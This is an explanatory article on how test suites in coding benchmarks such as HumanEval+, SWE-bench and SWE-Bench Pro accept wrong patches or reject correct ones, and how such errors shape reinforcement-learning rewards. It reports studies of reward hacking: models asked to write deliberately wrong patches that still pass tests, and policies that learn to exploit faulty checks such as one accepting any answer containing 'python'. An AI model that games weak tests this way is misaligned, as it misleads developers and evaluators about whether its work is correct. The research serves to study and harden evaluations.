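EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT with a problem's reference solution to generate difficult inputs. It then makes many small variations on them, such as adding one to a number or repeating an element of a list, and discards any that the problem doesn't allow. The expected outputs come from the reference solution. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem.

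Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on both HumanEval and HumanEval+. Pass rates were lower on HumanEval+, with the largest drop for any model between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts it had at each problem. The ranking also changed, as two open-weight models beat ChatGPT on HumanEval+ but not on HumanEval.

One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then turned them into a set, which in Python doesn't keep its elements in order. In the usual version of Python, small whole numbers often come out of a set in order anyway, so the program passed the original tests, with answers such as [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. EvalPlus added a test where both lists are [6, 8, 1], which the program fails because it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

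Having a few tests like this one matters more than the total number of tests. Liu and colleagues also made a version with about 16 tests per problem, choosing tests that caught faults or wrong programs the others missed. It was almost as effective as the version with 764.

The extended tests are only as reliable as the reference solutions, and Liu and colleagues found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) still adopted the extended tests because the original suites let wrong programs through.

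### How SWE-bench scores a patch

HumanEval tasks involve writing single functions, while most programming involves changing a large existing program. SWE-bench tests this with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) and a copy of the project from before the issue was resolved. An AI agent reads the issue and edits the code without seeing the tests used to check its changes.

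The tests come from the pull request in which a human programmer resolved the issue. They fall into two groups:

- Tests that fail before the reference patch and pass after it. These are meant to show that the patch resolves the issue.
- Tests that pass both before and after the reference patch. These are meant to show that the patch hasn't broken anything.

The harness applies the agent's patch and counts the task as resolved if all the tests in both groups pass. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

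Many developers use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional programmers checked. *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that this check measured only whether the tests reject valid patches, not whether they accept wrong ones.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a wrong patch that passed its tests. The issue concerned a function in seaborn, a library for drawing charts, that fits a curve to points and was supposed to handle missing values. Each point is a row with an x value and a y value. The reference patch drops every row in which either value is missing. An agent from IBM dropped the missing x values and the missing y values separately, then raised an error if the two columns differed in length.

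The project's test deletes both values from the same five rows, so the columns stay equally long and aligned, and the agent's patch passes. Yu and colleagues added a test in which only one x value is missing, and the patch raises an error instead of fitting the curve.

The patch can also produce a wrong result without raising an error. For example, suppose the data are four points on the curve y = x², with x running from 1 to 4, and the second point is missing its y value and the third its x value. The patch keeps 1, 2 and 4 for x, and 1, 9 and 16 for y. Both lists have three values, so the length check passes, and the function fits its curve to a set of points that includes (2, 9), which isn't in the data.

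The project's test was reasonable for its original purpose. Whoever wrote it already had the reference patch, wanted to show that the patch worked, and had no reason to anticipate this mistake.

### Comparing agents' patches with the reference

PatchDiff is a tool that searches for tests on which two patches behave differently. Its developers used it to study three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, which together produced 877 plausible patches on SWE-bench Verified.

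SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project unnoticed. The researchers first checked for this by running all of each project's tests, excluding flaky tests and tests of coding style. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference patch passed. In one case, an agent changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, and the existing code for decoding it failed one of Django's own tests. Running the full suite would fix this weakness in the benchmark.

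PatchDiff then looked for differences that the projects' own tests had missed. It identified the functions that a patch affected and used GPT-4o-mini to write tests for them. It ran each test 20 times with each of the two patches, and kept the test if one patch passed every time and the other failed at least once. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct, because the issue may leave some behaviour open. The researchers therefore examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand:

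- 22 (28.6%) were certainly wrong. Half of these resolved the issue but broke something else, and six resolved it for only some inputs.
- Four (5.2%) were certainly correct.
- For 51 (66.2%), the researchers couldn't tell, because neither the issue nor the project specified the behaviour that differed.

One of the undecided cases involved an error when saving a figure as a Python object in Matplotlib, another library for charts. Both patches prevent the error, but they differ in what happens when someone loads the figure again, which nobody had specified. The reference patch keeps the figure's canvas (the object it draws on) accessible, while the agent's patch leaves it empty.

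If the sample's rate of 28.6% holds for all 260 divergent patches, about 74 of them are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the full test suite without PatchDiff flagging them, which brings the estimated total to 97, or 11% of the 877 patches. The researchers put the effect on the agents' scores at 6.2 percentage points in one place and 6.4 in another.

This estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%. The true share is probably between these two figures, though PatchDiff will also have missed some differences.

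### New tests and close reading

Yu and colleagues took a similar approach with more agents. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, ran them on the patches that agents had submitted to the public leaderboards, and manually reviewed any disagreement with the reference patch. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong.

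They also found a fault in the harness, which reads test results from a text log by looking for lines that end in "ok". Some tests print a description on a separate line, and the harness mistook the description for the test's name. As a result, more than half of the Verified tasks had errors in their lists of tests. Correcting the fault exposed 79 wrong patches, some of which the new tests had also caught.

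Altogether, they found 169 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Scores near the top changed little. The leading agent on Verified dropped from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the agent in second place. The new tests probably missed some wrong patches, because an older model wrote them and they covered only tasks that some agent had already solved.

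In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 passing patches that an agent using GPT-4 had written for the full SWE-bench and compared them with the reference patches. They judged 32 incorrect and 37 incomplete, and another nine changed different files or functions from the reference. They attributed all 78 cases (31%) to weak tests.

In a further 82 cases (33%), the issue or its comments contained the solution. That makes the score a poor measure of the agent's ability, but a patch copied from a good solution can be correct. Aleithan and colleagues removed both groups and reported that the agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. Weak tests explain only part of this fall, because the higher score also included the copied solutions and 35 patches whose logs didn't confirm that they had passed. If we start from the 251 confirmed passes and remove only the 78 that weak tests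 let through, the score falls from 10.9% to 7.5%.

Even that may be too harsh. Aleithan and colleagues give a patch to Django's `OrderedSet`, which needed a way to go through its items in reverse, as an example of an incorrect fix. The reference patch reverses a dictionary and the agent's patch reverses the dictionary's keys, and the researchers conclude that the outputs are completely different. But reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches appear to do the same thing. Changing a different file from the reference isn't necessarily wrong either. Three people reviewed every patch, but running both patches on the same input is a more reliable way to check whether their outputs differ.

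### How many tasks would accept a wrong patch

The agents in these studies were trying to resolve the issues. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) instead measures how many tasks have tests that a deliberately wrong patch could pass. Rajan asked AI models to search for such patches on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ran each patch that passed and the reference patch on a set of inputs, and counted a task if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

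| Model doing the search | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. In the first two rows, the model had seen part of the reference patch, which showed it what to avoid. Without that help, it often wrote the correct fix by accident, and 28 of its 91 passing patches were essentially identical to the reference. If Rajan had assumed that every patch intended to be wrong actually was, the rates would have been too high. The model may also have remembered some fixes from its training data.

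All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy, so the percentages may not hold for the other ten. The rate also depends heavily on which model is trying to write a wrong patch that passes the tests. The stronger model succeeded on more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one against the same tests.

Rajan also tried R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Between two and four of 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch. The exact number is uncertain because Rajan hadn't kept the complete patches for two of the tasks and couldn't check them.

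Newer benchmarks vary a lot in the share of tasks on which wrong patches pass. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing faulty tasks before SWE-bench Pro V2 was released, but Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 tasks. It found them on nine of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, another 2026 benchmark.

### What maintainers would merge

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into its code. They may reject a patch that works if it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied these decisions in March 2026.

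METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 47 of the original human patches and 296 pull requests that AI agents had written, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They didn't know which were which, and decided whether they would merge each change or ask for more work.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR treated 68% as the highest rate an agent could reasonably be expected to reach, so it divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68. An agent with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rates were still an average of 24.2 percentage points below the automated test scores.

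Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjusted averages put the share of passing patches that were unfit to merge nearer to 40%, though METR describes it as roughly half.

That figure doesn't measure how many patches were functionally wrong. Maintainers who rejected a patch could give one of three main reasons: it didn't resolve the issue properly, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The first two are functional failures, so a patch rejected for either was a false pass. A patch with poor style may still do everything the issue asks.

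Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly resolve the issue. More of Claude 4 Opus's failures were only about code quality, which was mainly what Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than the Anthropic models'. Most of these quality problems don't affect what the program does, so better tests wouldn't have caught them.

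METR notes that each agent had only one attempt, while human programmers usually get feedback and revise their work, so the study doesn't show that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR also warns against treating one benchmark and one way of running the agents as representative.

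The models are also old. The newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and current models are much stronger. METR found some evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference was indistinguishable from noise among only the models that were the best of their time.

### Why the rates are so far apart

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as wrong. Rajan also examined patches that agents had written in earnest, from a public set of training data that included only patches that passed their tests. Among 873 patches whose text differed from the reference:

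- 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on at least one input.
- 19.4% behaved differently on an input that the issue described.
- 6.9% were wrong in the judgement of Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewed the differences in the second group.

One of the wrong patches loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. Many of the harmless differences involved things like output order or format. A second model reviewed the same cases, and its rate was somewhat higher. Both models agreed that at least 6.4% of the patches were wrong, and 10.5% were judged wrong by at least one of them. No person checked these cases. The corresponding rate for a second training set, based on R2E-Gym, was 5.4%.

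Estimates for DeepSWE vary even more widely. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches by the benchmark's leading models and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. TestJack, another method of auditing benchmarks, writes new tests for what the task requires and rejects any attempt that fails a test the reference solution passes. It rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined. The two studies looked at different attempts, but the gap probably comes more from how much evidence each required to call an attempt wrong. About 40% of the patches Rajan examined also differed from the reference solution on something the instructions mentioned. Rajan then counted a patch as wrong only if three separate reviews by AI models agreed.

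Some studies count tasks and others count patches, so the same weakness can produce very different percentages. *RoboBugBench* cites a finding that 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept at least one incorrect patch. The share of passing patches that are wrong could still be much lower. If agents submitted 20 passing patches for every task, and each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 88% of the tasks would have at least one wrong patch.

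The 15.7% that Yu and colleagues found comes from 26 tasks they chose because the tests were weak, so it can't be assumed to hold for all 500.

Further testing finds more wrong patches, but the new tests can also be mistaken. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used tests designed to catch wrong patches and rejected 19.78% of the patches that had previously passed on SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of this research, points out that the number of patches found wrong depends on the assumptions built into the new tests. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team found 53 tasks where their new tests were tied to details of the reference patch, and had to revise or remove them.

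The share of passing patches that are wrong depends on the agent as well as the tests, as with the programs in the previous section. The three agents in the PatchDiff study wrote patches that passed the tests for an average of 58.5% of tasks, and about 11% of those patches were wrong. So about 6.4% of all their patches passed but were wrong, and 41.5% failed. If all the failing patches were wrong, the tests accepted about 13% of the wrong patches.

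If the tests caught its mistakes just as often, an agent that wrote a correct patch for 90% of tasks would be wrong in only about 1.4% of the patches that passed. At the other extreme, GenProg hardly ever found a correct patch, and about 95% of its plausible patches were wrong.

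## Correct code that the tests reject

SWE-bench's tests also reject some correct patches, because the programmers who wrote the tests had one particular change in mind. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differed from the developers' own. Some of those changed a different part of the program.

### How a test can require more than the issue

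Some tests depend on a name that does not appear in the issue. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, read Python's type annotations. The reference patch does this with a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports before running any tests. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and so does every test in the file. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as an example of tests that are too narrow.

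Other tests accept only one of several reasonable results. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a task about a Django login form that no longer told the browser the maximum username length. The test requires the limit stored in the form to be the integer 255. One agent stored it as the text "255" and failed, although the resulting web page was the same. When Aggarwal and Hu changed the test to check the page instead, 22 of the 23 failed patches they reran passed.

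A test may even require exact wording. An issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The test requires a warning that the setting is deprecated, in words that contributors chose while discussing the pull request. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) points out that an agent can't see that discussion, and the issue contains no request for a warning.

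Some tests require behaviour described in an issue that the agent isn't shown. The function `nthroot_mod` in SymPy, a mathematics library, looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. The pull request fixed this and two other issues, and also made the function work when p isn't prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the agent sees only the one about zero. According to OpenAI, models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

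Tests can also copy a bug from the project's code. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a review of 100 random tasks from another benchmark, gives an example from a project called Flipt, whose "is not one of" operator originally did the same thing as "is one of". The number 3 isn't in the list [5, 3.14159, 4], so "is not one of" should return true, but the test expects false. The project later fixed the operator, but the benchmark still has the old test.

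Finally, a correct patch can fail because of the machine it runs on. OpenAI found that trouble setting up SWE-bench's environments could make tests fail regardless of the patch. The operating system and the version of Python can both affect the result. For example, Python normally joins the folder `data` and the file `out.txt` as `data/out.txt` on Linux and `data\out.txt` on Windows, so a test that expects the first form fails on Windows.

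### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove tasks like these. In 2024, OpenAI had three software developers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one reviewer thought the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded every task with a serious objection from any reviewer and chose the 500 Verified tasks from the rest.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on the tasks that models still found difficult. It had run its o3 model 64 times on each task and selected the 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%, or about 82 tasks:

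- 35.5% had tests that enforced details of one implementation, like the name `get_annotation`.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention, like the other two `nthroot_mod` issues.
- 5.1% had other problems.

A model can still pass some of these tests if it has memorized the project's history. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced `edit_only` around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Partly for this reason, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

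### One space or two

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks and gives agents more detailed instructions. One of its tasks is to write entries from a book's table of contents as text. The instructions specify the exact spacing and give an example, but the tests expect something else:

```
Instructions: " | Chapter 1 | 1"
Tests:        "  | Chapter 1 | 1"
```

The example in the instructions has one space before the first bar, but the tests require two. Because the tests compare the whole text, a program that follows the example fails. If the developers wanted two spaces, the instructions are wrong, but an agent reading them has no way to know that.

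OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as potentially broken, and OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%).

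OpenAI sorted most of the flaws into four groups:

- The tests enforce implementation details that the instructions don't specify.
- The instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- The tests check too little, so incomplete solutions can pass.
- The instructions are misleading or contradict the tests.

OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, five months after making it.

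This 30% includes tasks with the third kind of flaw, which lets incorrect code pass, so it isn't the share of tasks on which correct code fails. That flaw was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which leaves about 25% with one of the other problems. If correct code always failed on that 25%, and models passed only by writing correct code, no model could score above about 75%. But the best score was already 80.3%, so some models must have passed tasks in this group, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or remembering the original change.

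### Why METR found so few

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) seems to contradict the first audit. Maintainers in the study also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%).

Much of the difference comes from how OpenAI chose which tasks to audit. It looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, and a task with unfair tests is more likely to be in that group. The 82 flawed tasks are 59.4% of the 138 it audited but 16.4% of the full 500. The 362 tasks it didn't audit probably include more flawed ones.

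Tests that reject correct code account for a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. Suppose 50 of 500 tasks have tests that reject every correct patch. A model that solves 60% of the other 450 tasks fails 180 of them, so the unfair tests account for 50 of its 230 failures, or 22%. A model that solves 90% of those 450 tasks fails only 45 of them, so the unfair tests account for 50 of its 95 failures, or 53%.

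In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) examined all 500 tasks by hand and found this pattern. The pull request and the issue didn't match in 13.6% of the tasks. The share was 41.2% among the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, and 5.7% among tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Not all of these mismatches make the tests too strict, since some pull requests were incomplete or introduced new bugs.

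Aggarwal and Hu's estimate for the whole benchmark is higher. They asked two AI models whether every reasonable correct fix would pass each task's tests, and counted a task as over-strict if both answered no. By this measure, 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro were over-strict. On tasks with known answers, the two models together flagged 89% of the over-strict ones and 4% of the fair ones, but most of those tasks were clear cases.

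Even 23% is well above METR's 3.7%, but the two figures measure different things. A task can have over-strict tests even if the patch that failed them was wrong anyway. METR also counted a patch as valid only if a maintainer would merge it, so a working patch with poor style would not have counted.

METR's sample is also very small. The patches came from a pilot and a later check, and METR notes that it didn't choose them at random. Even for a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The result is some evidence that most failing patches deserved to fail, but it can't show that over-strict tests are rare.

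### Every added test can cause both errors to change

A program must pass every test to pass a suite, so adding a test can make more programs fail, whether correct or wrong, but never fewer. The best additions reject wrong programs without rejecting correct ones. For the median function, one such test is that [3, 1, 2] should give 2. A bad test would check that the result for [1, 2, 3] prints as "2". It would reject a correct function that returns 2.0 and still pass the function that never sorts. As with flaky tests, the risk of rejecting correct code increases as a suite grows.

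SWE-ABS had this problem with the 53 tasks whose new tests were tied to the reference patch. Yu and colleagues corrected those tests instead of dropping the tasks. The new tests then rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed before. Without the 53 tasks, they would have rejected 1,683, so the corrected tests accounted for 501 of the rejections.

Loosening tests can instead let incorrect code pass. Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model relax the tests for 108 of the tasks they had flagged, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% of them passed. If all the passing patches were correct, each of the top 30 agents would have solved 33 to 60 more tasks. But some of these patches may be wrong in ways that only the original tests could detect.

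To measure the effect of loosening alone, they also made the model relax the tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed the original tests, 29% now passed, mostly on five tasks. In four of those five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

One relaxed test shows how hard it is to accept correct patches without also accepting wrong ones. The issue is a request to move Pylint's data out of `~/.pylint.d`, with `~/.local/share` suggested as a standard location. The original test requires a different folder, meant for temporary copies of data, and none of the top 30 agents passed. The relaxed test accepts nearly any full path that includes Pylint's name. All 30 agents' patches pass it, but so would a wrong patch that used `/tmp/pylint`.

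### Measuring both rates

Running a test suite on the reference patch doesn't show how often the suite rejects other correct patches. Benchmark developers keep only tests that the reference passes, so the measured false-failure rate is always zero when the reference is the only correct example. A useful measurement needs several correct programs that solve the problem in different ways, as well as some wrong ones.

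Programming contests provide plenty of correct and incorrect submissions. *CodeContests+* (2025) describes a check that uses up to 100 of each per problem to measure the share of correct submissions that the tests accept and the share of incorrect ones that they reject.

*CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that HardTests, a set of contest tests designed to catch subtle errors, rejected 89.17% of incorrect solutions, compared with 81.52% for the original CodeContests tests. But HardTests also rejected almost a third of correct solutions, accepting only 68.06%.

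What a result from such a suite is worth depends on the model. These are the numbers for two models that each write 1,000 programs, using the HardTests rates:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs written | 100 | 900 |
| Correct programs accepted | 68 | 613 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 97 | 11 |
| Share of accepted programs that are correct | 41% | 98% |
| Correct programs rejected | 32 | 287 |
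| Wrong programs rejected | 803 | 89 |
| Share of rejected programs that are correct | 4% | 76% |

The tests are reliable when they reject the weak model's code, but not when they accept it. The strong model's passes are reliable, but a developer who studied its failures to find out what it couldn't do would mostly be looking at correct programs.

Better tests can catch more incorrect code and reject less correct code. *CodeContests-O* revised its tests over several rounds, using feedback on how well they worked. The final tests rejected 90.89% of incorrect solutions and accepted more of the correct ones than HardTests did.

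For larger programs, *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark whose tests use a program only through the interface named in the instructions, such as its command line or file format. A test written this way couldn't import `get_annotation` unless the instructions mentioned it. It could still require two spaces where the instructions show one, so someone also has to compare the expected results with the instructions.

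## What happens when tests are the training reward

When a wrong program passes its tests during training, the update makes the policy more likely to write that program again, which doesn't happen outside training.

Suppose a policy writes eight median functions for the same request. Two are correct, one is the version that never sorts, and five crash. A function's advantage is how many standard deviations its score lies above the group's average. If the tests accept only the two correct functions, each has an advantage of +1.73. If the tests also accept the version that never sorts, all three passing functions have an advantage of +1.29. The update then reinforces the wrong function as much as the correct ones, and the correct ones less than it would if the tests had rejected the wrong one.

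Training reinforces a false pass most when the policy can't solve the problem. If the unsorted function were the only one of the eight to pass, its advantage would be +2.65. A false failure leads the update to make correct code less likely. If the tests wrongly rejected one of the two correct functions and accepted only the other, the rejected function would have an advantage of −0.38.

### Errors at random

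The simplest case to analyse is a check that makes mistakes at random. It accepts each wrong program with probability a, the false-pass rate, and rejects each correct program with probability b, the false-failure rate. Let r be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The program's expected reward is then:

a + (1 − a − b)r

This gives a for a wrong program and 1 − b for a correct one. Every program gets the a, so it disappears when we subtract the group's average. What remains is the difference between correct and wrong programs:

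J = 1 − a − b

J, the share of correct programs a check accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts, is called Youden's index. A perfect check has a J of 1. A check that accepts correct and wrong programs equally often has a J of 0, and the policy learns nothing from it. If J is negative, wrong programs receive more reward on average than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse. The HardTests suite accepts 68.06% of correct contest solutions and 10.83% of wrong ones, so its J is about 0.57.

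Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies over a whole training run. In their simplest model, the policy writes a wrong program with probability w, which changes at this rate:

−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With any positive J, w falls towards 0. A lower J only slows this, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Resampling can improve results only up to a limit because it doesn't change the policy, whereas training changes how often the policy is right. But if the policy never writes a correct program, w is 1, the rate is zero and training can't start.

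In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps and flipped test verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False-pass rate | False-failure rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
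| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved whenever J was positive, barely changed when J was 0, and lost almost all its ability when J was only slightly negative. The runs ended while the scores from noisy and clean training were still apart, so the results don't show that noisy training eventually catches up.

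In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false passes did more harm than false failures. The formula suggests this is because false passes weaken the signal J/σ more when most programs are wrong. If every problem were equally hard, about 13% of the model's early programs would be correct. With a 70% false-failure rate, only about 4% of all programs would pass and σ would be 0.19. With a 70% false-pass rate, about 74% would pass and σ would be 0.44, making the signal less than half as strong. Once most programs are correct, false failures should slow training more. Rad and colleagues call false passes "especially dangerous", but if errors are purely random, that seems to depend on how good the policy already is.

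Many training setups also penalise the policy for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and that it writes more wrong programs at that point when the check gives a weaker signal. Training for longer doesn't make up for a poor check in these setups.

### Flipping one program or the whole group

Errors with the same J can also do different amounts of damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 MBPP problems. Each model wrote a group of 16 programs per problem, and the reward was the share of the problem's three tests that a program passed. In some runs, they occasionally flipped every result for a group, turning passes into failures and vice versa. In others, they decided whether to flip results separately for each program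 or each test result.

Flipping whole groups did little harm. Qwen3 8B's average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the clean runs at every rate tested up to 20%, and was about two points lower at 30%. Flipping individual programs or test results at a rate of only 10% lowered the two models' best scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points.

The difference comes from comparing programs within a group. Flipping a whole group changes every reward from r to 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is:

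(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At a rate of 15%, the average update points in the right direction at 70% of its normal strength.

Flipping rewards individually distorts the comparison between programs. If all 16 programs for a problem fail every test, their rewards are equal, so training without flips learns nothing from them. Flipping the whole group gives every program full marks, so the rewards are still equal. But if each reward has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, there is an 81% chance that at least one program gets full marks, and the update then reinforces whichever wrong programs had their rewards flipped. These mistakes have no consistent direction, but they add a lot of noise to a short training run.

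The evidence for the size of this gap is thin. The individual-flip settings had only one or two runs each, and all the scores come from the same 90 validation problems. For group flips at 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues also never flipped the penalty for answers without a code block, so part of the improvement under heavy noise may come from learning to format answers.

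### When the same wrong program always passes

Plesner and colleagues sampled new errors each time a problem came up in training, but a real test suite makes the same errors every time. The median function that doesn't sort its input always passes its three tests, because their lists are already sorted. The false-pass rate is therefore 1, so J is 0 even if the tests never fail a correct function, and the reward doesn't favor a correct function over this one.

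*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an experiment on errors of this kind. It was preregistered, meaning its author fixed the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting data. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. One set of runs rewarded programs that passed MBPP's original tests. The other used only the much larger set of tests that EvalPlus added. Both sets of runs used the same 250 problems, the same settings and 400 steps, with five random seeds each.

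The original tests paid out much more reward, but the resulting models were about equally good:

- Rewards during training were 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests.
- On 292 problems that neither set of runs had trained on, scored with the added tests, the models trained on the added tests did better by only 0.20 points. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.74.

The preregistered criterion for "little harm" was a gap below 1.5 points, and the result meets it comfortably. But training raised the models' scores only slightly, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.7 points, which would be about a third of the average improvement.

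Of the 2,821 apparent false passes, which earned a reward but failed the added tests, the author confirmed 47.57% as wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as an added test that rejected correct code or used an input the problem didn't allow. The confirmed share started at 68.84% and fell as the author found more faults in the added tests, so anyone who trusts the bigger suite completely will overestimate the number of false passes.

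The policy didn't learn to produce more false passes. They made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. When a false pass and a correct program appeared in the same group, they had the same advantage, so the update didn't favour either. In about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every pass was false. This gave the policy some push towards false passes, but not enough to cause a measurable increase in 400 steps.

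Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, also showed no growth, including in new runs of 800 steps. The 800-step result is fairly convincing for deepseek-coder, but the Llama experiment would probably not have detected a rise of four points.

A small audit before training predicted which problems would have high rates of false passes. It sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones. On problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of all false passes.

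All three models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems are short functions with few ways to pass the tests except by trying to solve the problem. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about stronger models that can look for weaknesses in their tests, or about longer tasks with more such weaknesses.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Some errors become more common as training goes on, because the policy can cause them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied these with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check such answers exactly, so the researchers could add errors to the reward deliberately and still measure how good the policy really was. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with different faulty checks. These are the shares of problems the models got right in one attempt:

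| Fault in the check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

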